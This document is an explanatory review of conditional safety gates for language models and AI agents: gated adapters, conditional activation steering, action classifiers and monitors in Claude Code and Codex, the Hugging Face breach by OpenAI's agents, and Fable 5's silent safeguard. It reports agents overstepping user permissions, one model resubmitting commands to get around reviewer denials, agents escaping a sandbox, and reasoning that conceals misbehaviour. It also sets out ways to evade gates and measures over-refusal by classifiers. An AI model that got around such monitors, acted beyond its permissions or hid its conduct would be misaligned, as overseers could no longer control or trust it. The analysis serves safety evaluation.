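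However, a harmless prompt with *g* = 0.49 counts as correctly routed even though it gets nearly half of the adapter's effect. The average gap between the scores of harmful and harmless prompts is a more informative measure. On Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, it grew from 0.09 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.24 at 7 billion, whereas a clean on-off switch would have a gap close to 1. The gate on the 7-billion-parameter model still ranked prompts well, scoring a harmful prompt above a harmless one about 96% of the time. Harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 29% to 2%, and maths results did not change. This may be possible despite the small gap because a small amount of the adapter is enough to produce a refusal, or because maths problems score well below the harmless prompts used to measure the gap.

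The results are good evidence that a gated adapter can preserve more maths ability than one that is always on. The paper doesn't test the same gate with a fixed refusal in place of the adapter, so the results don't show that changing the model is better than blocking.

### Three paths from one probe

Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SafeThinker*, combine a block with two ways of changing the model. A probe on the model's last layer estimates the probability *p* that a request is harmful. It is more elaborate than a linear probe, and the model's own weights stay fixed while it trains. With the team's settings, the paths are:

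```
p > 0.85:           fixed refusal
0.15 ≤ p ≤ 0.85:    the model and its "twin" choose the first tokens together
p < 0.15:           the twin answers
```

The twin is the same model with an adapter trained to refuse harmful requests, even when the answer has already started to comply. Even the requests that look safest go to the twin, because the probe often gives a low score to attacks that supply the opening of a harmful answer.

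On the middle path, the system compares the two models' probabilities for the next token. If they are similar enough, it mixes them, with a weight of 0.8 on the twin. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the original model gives "Sure" 90% and "Sorry" 10%, while the twin gives them 20% and 80%. The mixture gives "Sorry" 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 80% = 66%. If the models disagree more sharply, for example if the original gives "Sure" 95% and the twin gives it 5%, the system takes the twin's top choice, "Sorry". Fang and colleagues criticise ordinary safety training for acting mainly on an answer's first few tokens, but this part of their own method acts on only the first two.

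They also varied the cutoffs on Qwen2.5 7B. The table adds up their counts for 951 jailbreak attempts and 3,051 ordinary tasks.

| Cutoffs for *p* | Jailbreaks: refused / mixed / twin | Ordinary tasks: refused / mixed / twin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 and 0.90 | 0 / 951 / 0 | 0 / 1,733 / 1,318 |
| 0.15 and 0.85 | 12 / 937 / 2 | 2 / 6 / 3,043 |
| 0.20 and 0.80 | 68 / 860 / 23 | 2 / 6 / 3,043 |

With the chosen cutoffs, the fixed refusal stops only 12 of the 951 jailbreaks, and nearly all the others take the middle path. A shift of 0.05 in the cutoff moves all 1,572 database questions in the test to a different path, because they all scored between 0.10 and 0.15. The ordinary tasks contain no harmless requests chosen to sound dangerous, so the two mistaken refusals are weak evidence of how the system would treat a chemist or a security engineer.

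On Qwen2.5 7B, the full SafeThinker system cut the success rates of the five kinds of jailbreak from between 28% and 85% to between 0% and 9.4%. Performance in ordinary use mostly fell only slightly, although Llama 3 8B's accuracy on database questions dropped from 97% to 93%.

The gate's own contribution is less clear. When Fang and colleagues removed it on Llama 3 and sent everything through the mixing step, they stopped exactly as many jailbreaks as with the full system. Sending everything to the twin worked better against attacks that supply the start of an answer, which succeeded 0.6% of the time, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% against the full system. The gate may still improve ordinary answers or save time, but they don't report the quality of ordinary answers without it.

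### Conditional steering and its successors

Activation steering changes the numbers inside the model directly. In 2023, Turner and colleagues showed that adding a fixed list of numbers, a steering vector *v*, to the hidden state *h* at a chosen layer changes what the model writes. A factor *α* sets the strength:

```
h' = h + α·v
```

A vector that induces refusal makes the model refuse harmless requests too. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, added a gate to fix this. They called the method CAST. It uses a second vector, *c*, for the kind of request that should trigger the change, and a threshold *θ*:

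```
h' = h + α·v    if similarity(h, c) > θ
h' = h          otherwise
```

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between *h* and its projection onto *c*, so it does not depend on their lengths. In some layers the comparison with the threshold is reversed, so an automatic search picks the layer, threshold and direction of comparison that best separate the training examples.

To find *v*, the team recorded the model's hidden states as it processed the same instructions followed by openings like "Sorry, I can't" or "Sure! Let me", then extracted the main direction in which the two sets of states differed. They found *c* the same way, using harmful and harmless prompts. Neither step changes the model's weights. Most of the experiments take less than an hour to repeat.

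In one example, a small Qwen model with the refusal vector always on refused to name two countries that use the euro. With the condition, it answered, though it listed the European Union as one of the countries. On 450 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts, the refusal rates changed as follows:

| Model | Harmful prompts refused: before → after | Harmless prompts refused: before → after |
|---|---|---|
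| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

Lee and colleagues also combined conditions into rules, such as refusing requests that are about hate speech or ask for a legal opinion. Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse everything outside one subject, which would suit a health assistant. This restriction worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, because hate speech is more distinct from other subjects. Subtracting *v* instead of adding it removes refusals, which can weaken a model's safeguards.

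The test was easy because the harmless prompts came from the same collection of ordinary instructions as the training examples. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, tried CAST's condition on unfamiliar material with Llama 3.1. At the layer (13) and threshold (0.25) that the search had chosen, the condition triggered steering on many harmless maths problems. Another gate, which compares each prompt with typical harmful and harmless examples, missed many disguised attacks. *ALTSTEER*'s own gate measures how closely the hidden state points in the model's refusal direction, averages the result over all layers, and steers if the average is above zero.

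Other successors changed different parts of the formula:

- AdaSteer (2025) varies the strength of the steering with the input, and SafeSwitch (2025) uses a trained probe to decide when to steer, as Kwon and colleagues describe.
- Angular steering rotates the activations instead of adding to them, and another method builds a new vector from each input, according to *Don't Lose Focus* (2026).
- *GAPS* (2026) makes a separate decision for each neuron at each step of the answer, whereas earlier gates apply the whole vector or a scaled copy of it.
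- Outside safety, *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) uses a condition to tell valid arguments from invalid ones. A refined version raised one small Llama model's accuracy by up to 15 percentage points.

*ALTSTEER* also changes what the steering produces. Kwon and colleagues found that earlier methods often led to a short stock refusal, so they use two vectors, one for refusing and one for explaining and suggesting a safe alternative. Their strengths change as the answer grows. For token *i* of an answer with a maximum length of *T*:

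```
refusal strength      = starting value × (1 − √(i/T))
alternative strength  = starting value × (1 + √(i/T))
```

When the answer reaches a quarter of the maximum length, the refusal vector is at half strength and the alternative vector is at one and a half times its starting strength. The answer should therefore begin as a refusal and end as help with something safe. This is probably better than a stock refusal for a legitimate user flagged by mistake, but it is still not the answer they asked for.

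All these gates depend on harmful requests producing different activations from harmless ones. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) reports that adding jailbreak text to a harmful request moves its activations towards those of harmless requests. A gate can then miss requests that the steering is meant for.

### How these failures differ from a failed block

Training that alters a model for every input needs no detector, so a request can't avoid its effects by getting a low score. However, every user gets the altered model. Conditional methods can leave the model unchanged for most users, but a request the detector misses then gets the original model with little or no added protection. SafeThinker compromises by sending even low-risk requests to the twin, so everyone gets a slightly altered model.

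In these systems, a correct flag may stop only part of the harm, whereas with a hard gate that works as intended it stops all of it. This resembles fallback, with the altered model in place of the second one, so a developer needs the same figure *r*, the share of harm that still gets through. Refusal rates alone aren't enough to find *r*. The XSTest figures in *CLEAR* come from matching an answer's opening words, but an answer can open with an apology and then give the instructions, or help safely without apologising.

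Partial changes are also harder to track than blocks. A developer can count blocks and send each one to a reviewer. With CLEAR, every request has some value of *g*, and a logged value of 0.3 doesn't show whether the answer changed. To find out, the developer has to rerun the request with *g* = 0 and compare the two answers, which is practical for a sample but not for all traffic.

Users are even less likely to notice. After a refusal, they can rephrase the request, complain or try another service, but if they get a vaguer or less accurate answer, they may blame their own question or trust the answer. With CLEAR, Gemma solved about five fewer maths problems in every hundred, and a user could not have told why from the answers. The problem is worse if the company doesn't disclose the method at all, as when Anthropic used methods of this kind in Fable 5. A pipeline could return the gate's score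 with each answer, much as Anthropic's API marks a fallback. That would let legitimate users recognise an altered answer, but it would also show attackers how close they had come to getting past the gate.

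## Gates on the actions of AI agents

The gates in the earlier sections check text, which does no harm until somebody uses it. In an AI agent, the model proposes an action, such as running a command, editing a file or making a payment, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result. The model then proposes the next action. A gate on an agent has to allow or block each action before it runs, because deleting a database or making a payment may be impossible to undo.

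A command's risk is hard to judge from its text alone. Deleting a folder is routine in a scratch directory but disastrous on a company's live server, and it may be acceptable only if the user asked for it. A single task can also involve hundreds of actions, so a gate with even a low false-positive rate can interrupt many tasks.

Often only the user knows whether an action is acceptable, so many agents can stop and ask. In the earlier cost model, this is human review with the user as the reviewer.

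### Execute, ask or refuse

Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, trained a guard model with 4 billion parameters to choose one of three paths for each action. Before the action runs, the guard receives a snapshot of the situation:

- a note about the user's preferences, if there is one (for example, that the user wants to confirm anything irreversible)
- the task the user set
- the kind of application, such as email or health records
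- the agent's earlier actions and their results
- the proposed action

The guard should execute actions that only read data or make a small, contained change. It should ask when the snapshot leaves something unclear, such as a payment with no amount, two files with the same name, or an approval reported second-hand. It should also ask before a single step with large, irreversible effects. It should refuse actions that are unacceptable whatever the user wants, such as sending internal data to an outsider or destroying audit records.

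Safety Sentry writes some brief reasoning, then one of three special tokens that stand for the decisions, then a reason and, if it is asking, a question for the user. The software reads the probabilities of the three tokens, much as it does with "safe" and "unsafe" in an ordinary guard model. Let *p_E*, *p_A* and *p_R* be the probabilities for execute, ask and refuse, and *τ* an adjustable threshold:

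```
if p_R is the largest of the three:      refuse
otherwise, if p_E / (p_E + p_A) ≥ τ:     execute
otherwise:                               ask
```

Suppose the guard assigns 54% to execute, 36% to ask and 10% to refuse. The ratio of execute to execute plus ask is 0.54 / 0.90 = 0.60. Chen and colleagues found that the threshold with the lowest combined error was 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a database and 0.38 for a ticketing system. With these thresholds, the guard would ask first in the password manager and execute in the other two.

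Changing *τ* has no effect on refusals, so a developer who adjusts it to reduce interruptions can't accidentally weaken refusals. But the rule doesn't use *p_R* unless refusal is the most likely decision. If the guard assigns 50% to execute, 5% to ask and 45% to refuse, the ratio is 0.91, and the action runs even in the password manager. If 45% were a true probability, no sensible weighting of the possible errors would allow that. A second threshold could send such an action to the user whenever *p_R* exceeds a few per cent.

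The training and test data contain 9,203 proposed actions. About half come from agents working in real business applications on the team's servers, and the rest come from public benchmarks. Two language models labelled each action, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set. In the table, a question is needless if the action should have run without it, and missed if the action ran when the guard should have asked.

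| Guard | Correct decisions | Unacceptable actions refused | Needless questions | Missed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 91.0% | 92.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 82.1% | 13.5% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 52.0% | 8.3% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.6% | 61.0% | 3.7% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5 4B (Safety Sentry before training) | 52.0% | 56.1% | 23.0% | 47.0% |

DeepSeek-V3 produced the fewest needless questions, but only because it produced few questions of any kind. The comparison favours Safety Sentry because it was trained on labels from Chen and colleagues, while the other models got only the same snapshots and written instructions. Part of the gap therefore reflects where the team drew the line between asking and executing. On an email service absent from the training data, Safety Sentry was right on 85.4% of 198 actions and Claude Opus 4.7 on 80.8%, a difference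 of nine actions.

The 5% figure for missed questions is also less reliable than it looks. When the team repeated the training with what appear to be the same settings, accuracy fell only to 89.5%, but the share of missed questions rose to 16%. None of the columns shows how often the guard executed an action it should have refused. The 7% of unacceptable actions that it didn't refuse may include some that it asked the user about, and an attentive user could still have stopped those.

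Safety Sentry adapted well to the user's preferences. Chen and colleagues built pairs of snapshots that differed only in the note about those preferences and had different correct decisions. Safety Sentry's accuracy was 88.4% without the note and 87.0% with it, while Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 72.5% to 56.5%. On a separate set of 100 examples, contradictory or outdated permissions in the notes reduced Safety Sentry's accuracy from 87% to 81%.

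The check adds 1.57 seconds to each action, compared with 3.75 seconds for the agent's own work. Over 100 actions, the user waits about two and a half minutes longer.

### When people approve everything

An approval request protects the user only if the user reads it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was designed to ask for approval before running a command or changing a file. Users accept 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

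A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention. If 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly careful user accepts 99.9% of all requests. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, so they read some requests closely, although many who reject a plan probably just want a different one.

An experiment by Anthropic gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to work on coding tasks, and once in each session it replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

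The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code or data at risk, and developers guarding their own company's servers might be more careful. But the low stakes can't easily explain the decline during a session, because the stakes stayed the same throughout. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it was about to replace these requests with an automated check.

Asking the user for approval, as a design like Safety Sentry's does, stops few dangerous commands if users reject only 5% of them. About a third of the actions in Safety Sentry's test set require asking the user. Real work would contain fewer such actions, but an agent that asked that often would wear out its user within a single task.

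Frequent approval requests also lead people to remove the gate. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with approval requests turned off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of internal users at OpenAI had pre-approved every command starting with "python". Since a Python command can run almost any program, this rule disables most of the check.

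### The permission classifier in Claude Code

Auto mode hands most approvals to a classifier. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on several of its paid plans in August 2026. An action can take one of three routes:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run at once. So do actions that match a narrow rule the user has set.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because the user can review them with version control, software that records every change.
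3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The classifier is a two-stage cascade. Both stages use the same model, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the version of the classifier Anthropic first described. The first stage outputs yes or no as a single token and is instructed to lean towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage receives the same material and generates reasoning before its decision. The two prompts differ only in their last instruction, so the second stage can reuse nearly all of the first stage's processing.

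Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions, 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Legitimate actions blocked | Real oversteps missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false positives but also overturns some correct flags. The 17% miss rate represents about nine misses in only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

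The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. Leaving these out keeps the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action, and keeps hostile instructions on a web page from reaching the classifier. But if an agent cancels job "abc123", the classifier can't check whether the agent looked up that name or made it up. Anthropic has since added some facts to the classifier's input, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

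When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user to step in, or ends the session if no user is present. After a false positive, the agent therefore usually needs only one retry. That makes a false positive rate of 0.4% tolerable, even though an agent taking 100 legitimate actions would have a 33% chance of at least one mistaken block.

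In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the dangerous commands shown to the testers, including 800 that the testers approved. Adding the testers as a second check would have stopped only six more.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

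An outside test gave much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tried auto mode on tasks with a clear goal but a deliberately unclear scope, such as which branches or jobs the agent could delete. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the study, auto mode let through 115 of 142 actions it should have stopped (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones (20%).

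Going by the summary's figures, 51 of the 115 misses never reached the classifier. Unchecked file edits were a particular problem, according to the study. An edit inside the project folder can change what a live system does, even if it is easy to undo. The classifier also missed 70% of the dangerous actions that did reach it. These rates come from hard cases, chosen because the user's permission was ambiguous, and a language model did most of the labelling. They are still consistent with Anthropic's own finding that the classifier infers consent too readily. Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

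### Approvals and review in Codex

OpenAI's Codex uses a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the operating system limits which files the agent can change and whether it can use the network. An approval policy sets when the agent must ask for approval. OpenAI lists three common settings: ask before any command outside a trusted set, ask only before leaving the sandbox, or never ask. The developer can choose whether the requests go to the user or to Auto-review, a second Codex agent that approves or denies them.

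Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Auto-review approved | 713 |
| Auto-review denied, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Auto-review denied, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, the user would have faced 720 requests instead of three. Auto-review approves 99% of the requests it receives, an even higher share than people do in Claude Code. Because this rate doesn't show whether it reviews carefully, it has to be tested on actions known to be dangerous. On artificial cases, it denied 90.3% of actions that overstepped the user's instructions. It also denied 99.3% of actions prompted by hostile text in three serious categories, such as leaking secrets, and 90.2% when less serious categories were included.

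OpenAI's developer guide *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that sees more than Anthropic's classifier does. The reviewer can read the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions, though not its hidden reasoning. The extra context can show where a job number came from, but it also exposes the reviewer to the agent's own account of what it is doing. When Anthropic tried including this material, its classifier did worse at catching oversteps.

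After a denial, the agent must find a substantially safer way or stop and ask. Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. The user can override a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer may deny the retry. If a review times out, Codex tells the agent that the timeout doesn't prove the action unsafe. The guide doesn't describe a timeout as approval, so the gate presumably blocks the action.

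This arrangement depends on the agent accepting a denial. OpenAI tested two models at their highest reasoning setting, starting each run just after Auto-review had denied an action. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the denial in 5% of runs, mostly by resubmitting a similar command, and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

Auto-review never examines actions that stay inside the sandbox. If the sandbox includes a folder of irreplaceable data, the agent can delete it without a review. OpenAI therefore advises developers who find that too many routine actions need approval to expand the sandbox boundary by allowing specific folders and commands, instead of granting broad permissions.

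Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, compared both products on 72 scenarios in which hostile text tried to redirect the agent, with ten attempts at each. Anthropic reports that no attempt succeeded against three of its models in auto mode. Attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 5.83% of attempts with Auto-review and 19.03% without it. With permission checks off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models still succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. Auto-review therefore clearly helped, but the test provides almost no evidence of how much auto mode's gate contributes, because Anthropic's models resisted nearly every attack without it.

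### The monitor on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also trains its models to ask users for approval. Astra works under a confirmation policy, a set of instructions that specify when it should ask, for example before a purchase. In OpenAI's tests in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, the policy cut the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. The acting model itself decides whether to ask, so the policy resembles a trained refusal more than a gate.

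OpenAI shipped a separate gate, a monitor, with Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the monitor covers every external use in which the model calls tools, at a "significant compute cost". Auto-review assesses individual requests to leave the sandbox, whereas the monitor follows the whole task and can also react to behaviour inside the sandbox.

OpenAI admits that the monitor will sometimes pause or stop legitimate work, which may include defensive cybersecurity, tasks with no obvious connection to security, and long-running agent tasks. The announcement gives no rate for these interruptions. Stopping a task can also cause damage that refusing to answer a question does not. For example, an agent stopped halfway through moving customer records may leave them split between two systems.

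Mistaken stops could easily outnumber correct ones. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra, and its monitor flagged 34 for serious misbehaviour, such as taking a password from a running service to read private messages. If every flag was correct, serious misbehaviour occurred in about 1 task in 1,600. At that rate, if a monitor caught all such tasks and wrongly stopped 1 in 1,000 of the others, about three in five of its stops would be mistaken. Customers' tasks differ from those of OpenAI's staff, so the proportion could be higher or lower for them.

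The monitor also depends partly on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals misbehaviour less often than that of earlier models. OpenAI's tests suggest that the monitor could detect many highly destructive acts from the actions alone. The reasoning matters most for detecting subtler misbehaviour, which can look like an honest mistake.

### The Hugging Face breach

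In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI acknowledges that the models had reduced safeguards. It had turned off the classifiers that protect its products and made the models less likely to refuse cyber requests. Such tests measure what a model can do, and a gate that blocked attacks would prevent that measurement. Because the production classifiers were off, the breach isn't an example of production gates failing.

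Based on its own retrospective testing, OpenAI says it believes that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. A heading in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* makes the weaker claim that the safeguards would have "detected" the incident.

A detector prevents harm only if its flag stops the action or reaches someone who stops it. OpenAI had warning signs before the Hugging Face breach. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal team saw in late May that models were reaching the open internet from their sandbox, and an alert in June did not stop the evaluation.

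Testing a classifier on the recorded actions afterwards can show which ones it would have flagged, but it can't show what the agents would have tried next. The agents were persistent, and SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports that Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 recorded actions over a weekend. A gate that stopped the whole run at the first flag could have prevented the breach even if it missed many actions. If the gate blocked only single actions and let the agents continue, it would have had to catch every route that worked.

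For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring of all training and evaluations that involve tools. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitor finding something of concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they can't. The agent that Chen and colleagues timed could take about 960 actions in that hour.

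## False positives, silent safeguards and verified access

OpenAI gave no figure for how often its monitor on Astra stops legitimate work. Anthropic has published several such figures for Claude Fable 5, and outside testers have published others. These figures range from under 5% to 100%, mostly because they measure different things.

### What "under 5% of sessions" counts

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with deliberately broad classifiers. It warned that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, but said they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic put robustness and coverage first so that it could launch sooner, and left precision for later.

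The 5% includes correct flags, so it is not a false-positive rate, which is the share of legitimate requests that the gate flags. The correct flags probably make little difference, though, since few sessions are harmful. The bigger problem is that most sessions don't involve biology or hacking, so the average can be low even if the gate diverts nearly every request on those subjects. A session can also contain one request or several hundred, so the same 5% could come from very different rates per request.

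Some of these fallbacks were intentional, because at launch Anthropic meant most biology and chemistry requests to go to Claude Opus 4.8. A student's question about cell division is legitimate, so flagging it is a false positive in the sense used here, even though the classifier followed its rules. Anthropic would have to change those rules to help that student, since retraining the classifier on the same ones would not.

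### What outside testers measured

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports a small, informal test that shows how unevenly the flags were distributed. The tester took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, and sent each one separately through Claude Code, asking for only the letter of the answer. As a control, the tester sent the same questions to Opus 4.8.

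| Subject | Blocked on Fable 5 | Blocked on Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High-school maths, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| All subjects | 43 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes, and another was about how long the body takes to restore an energy store in the muscles after hard exercise.

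The tester's headline figure of 36% includes 11 questions on virology, which the tester added because the gate was supposed to flag it. Without virology and computer security, the rate is 32 of 90, also 36%. Both averages depend on the tester's choice of subjects, so the rates for single subjects are more informative, but they are imprecise. Fifteen blocks out of 15 are compatible with a true rate as low as 78%. High-school biology was blocked at a higher rate than virology, but if the two had the same true rate, a gap this large would still occur about one time in ten.

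The test is undated, but its results are consistent with the launch settings. Opus 4.8 answered every question, which suggests that the blocks came from Fable 5's classifiers rather than from the questions or the software. For each block, the tester got an error message instead of an answer from Opus 4.8, so a false positive in this test meant getting no answer.

The same gate also affected professional evaluations. The news article *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, found that Fable 5 fell back in about 8% of the tasks in its main index. Most of these were science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, it fell back in about 35% of tasks.

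The Agents' Last Exam numbers are slightly inconsistent. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of those in which Opus 4.8 took part. If 35% of tasks involved Opus 4.8, the overall pass rate should be 21.0%, but the evaluators reported 22.0%. They may have counted diverted tasks differently for the two figures.

Vals AI, another testing company, scored Fable 5 in two ways, once with Opus 4.8 answering the questions Fable 5 refused and once with every refusal counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% the first way and 55.56% the second. The gap comes entirely from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 got right, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.6% of the questions. On Vals AI's overall index, the two methods differ by only 0.22 percentage points. A company that looked only at the index would conclude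 that the gate hardly matters, even though a chemist asking questions like these without the fallback would lose more than a third of the answers.

With fallback, the same chemist would lose very little, at least on exam questions. Fable 5 still placed second on GPQA Diamond with a score of 93.18%, even though Opus 4.8 answered much of the test. The loss is probably larger on research tasks, where Fable 5 has a bigger lead over Opus 4.8.

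### A safeguard that users couldn't see

In its launch post, Anthropic listed three subjects that the classifiers covered: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. It also promised to tell users about every fallback. The 319-page system card described a fourth subject, the development of frontier language models, which includes building the systems that train them and designing AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively, and users would not be notified.

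Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the original passage. Anthropic said it would weaken the answers by methods such as modifying the prompt, steering the model's activations or applying a small trained adapter. It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened about 30% of their requests. AI companies probably send far more than average, so the real share was probably lower. Still, a safeguard that affects 3 requests in 10,000 overall can affect a large part of one team's work. The affected sessions involved no fallback, so they were among the 95% of sessions in which, according to the launch post, Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5.

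Anthropic gave two reasons for restricting the subject. It worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service also already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models, but that rule is less effective against customers who are willing to break it.

### The case for hiding it

Developers can restrict a subject without hiding the restriction. Anthropic's explanation for hiding one, which Willison (2026) reproduces in a second post, was that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said an invisible safeguard can have a narrower target and cause very few false positives.

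The argument depends on how large a safety margin the gate needs. Suppose harmful requests score 0.6 or higher, and an attacker can lower any score by 0.2 by rewording the request. If the threshold is 0.6, a harmful request that scored 0.7 now scores 0.5 and passes. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would catch it, but would also flag every harmless request that scores between 0.3 and 0.6.

To find wording that gets past the gate, an attacker needs to know which attempts worked, and a visible flag shows this every time. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay that criticises the policy after making the best case for it, cites work by the UK AI Security Institute showing that an automated search could find universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's classifiers using only that signal. If the gate instead makes an answer slightly worse, the attacker has to judge the quality of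 each answer, which is slow and unreliable. The developer can then remove the safety margin, so the gate affects fewer harmless requests.

How well this works depends on who the attacker is. One reader of the essay argued that a well-funded foreign laboratory would learn to recognise the weak answers after a few hours of study, so the policy would fool only ordinary users. Another replied that somebody who has never seen the model at full strength has nothing to compare it with. A laboratory could get some idea by giving the same task to Opus 4.8, but only if the safeguard made Fable 5 clearly worse than Opus 4.8.

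### What critics feared

The critics' main complaint was that researchers could no longer interpret their own results. Suppose a researcher has Fable 5 write the code for two training methods, and the second method performs worse. The method may be worse, the model may have made an ordinary mistake, or the safeguard may have weakened the code. Without a notice, the researcher can't tell which happened, even if the safeguard never affected the request.

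This doubt can easily do more harm than the flags themselves. Suppose 10,000 of a million requests concern machine learning, and doubting an answer does a hundredth as much harm as a refusal. The doubt then does as much harm as 100 refusals. By the earlier estimate, a visible fallback does about a tenth as much harm as a refusal, so it would take 1,000 mistaken fallbacks to match the doubt. The hidden safeguard affected only about 300 requests in a million, rightly or wrongly. The hundredth is a guess, but even at a thirtieth of that value, the doubt would do as much harm as 33 mistaken fallbacks.

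The essay makes several further objections:

- Users can't report a false positive that they don't notice. Complaints had helped Anthropic make earlier classifiers more precise, and a silent safeguard would cut off that information.
- The safeguard could expand to more subjects without anyone outside the company being sure of it. Users might notice worse answers but not know the cause.
- Safety research uses many of the same techniques as frontier development. Researchers whom the essay's author consulted couldn't tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard, and hesitated to use Fable 5 at all.
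- If silence makes a gate harder to defeat, it's unclear why Anthropic didn't use it for cybersecurity, where misuse seems more dangerous.

A silent false positive can also be harmful in cybersecurity. A defender who asks for the flaws in a program and gets a deliberately incomplete list may conclude that the program is safe and release it.

Other critics objected to the restriction itself, whether or not users could see it. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, who argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy strengthened the suspicion that companies use safety to justify monopolies.

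### The reversal

Anthropic backed down within about two days. It apologised and told reporters it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests on frontier development would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged requests on the other subjects already did. On 11 June it rewrote the relevant passage of the system card and recorded the change in a list of corrections.

The visible version had a drawback that followed from Anthropic's own argument. Goldman reports the company's warning that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. One reader of the essay was soon switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The reader said that Opus 4.8 did the work well and that only the notice revealed the switch. A narrower hidden safeguard might have left this request alone, but if it had intervened, the reader would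 not have known there was a mistake to report.

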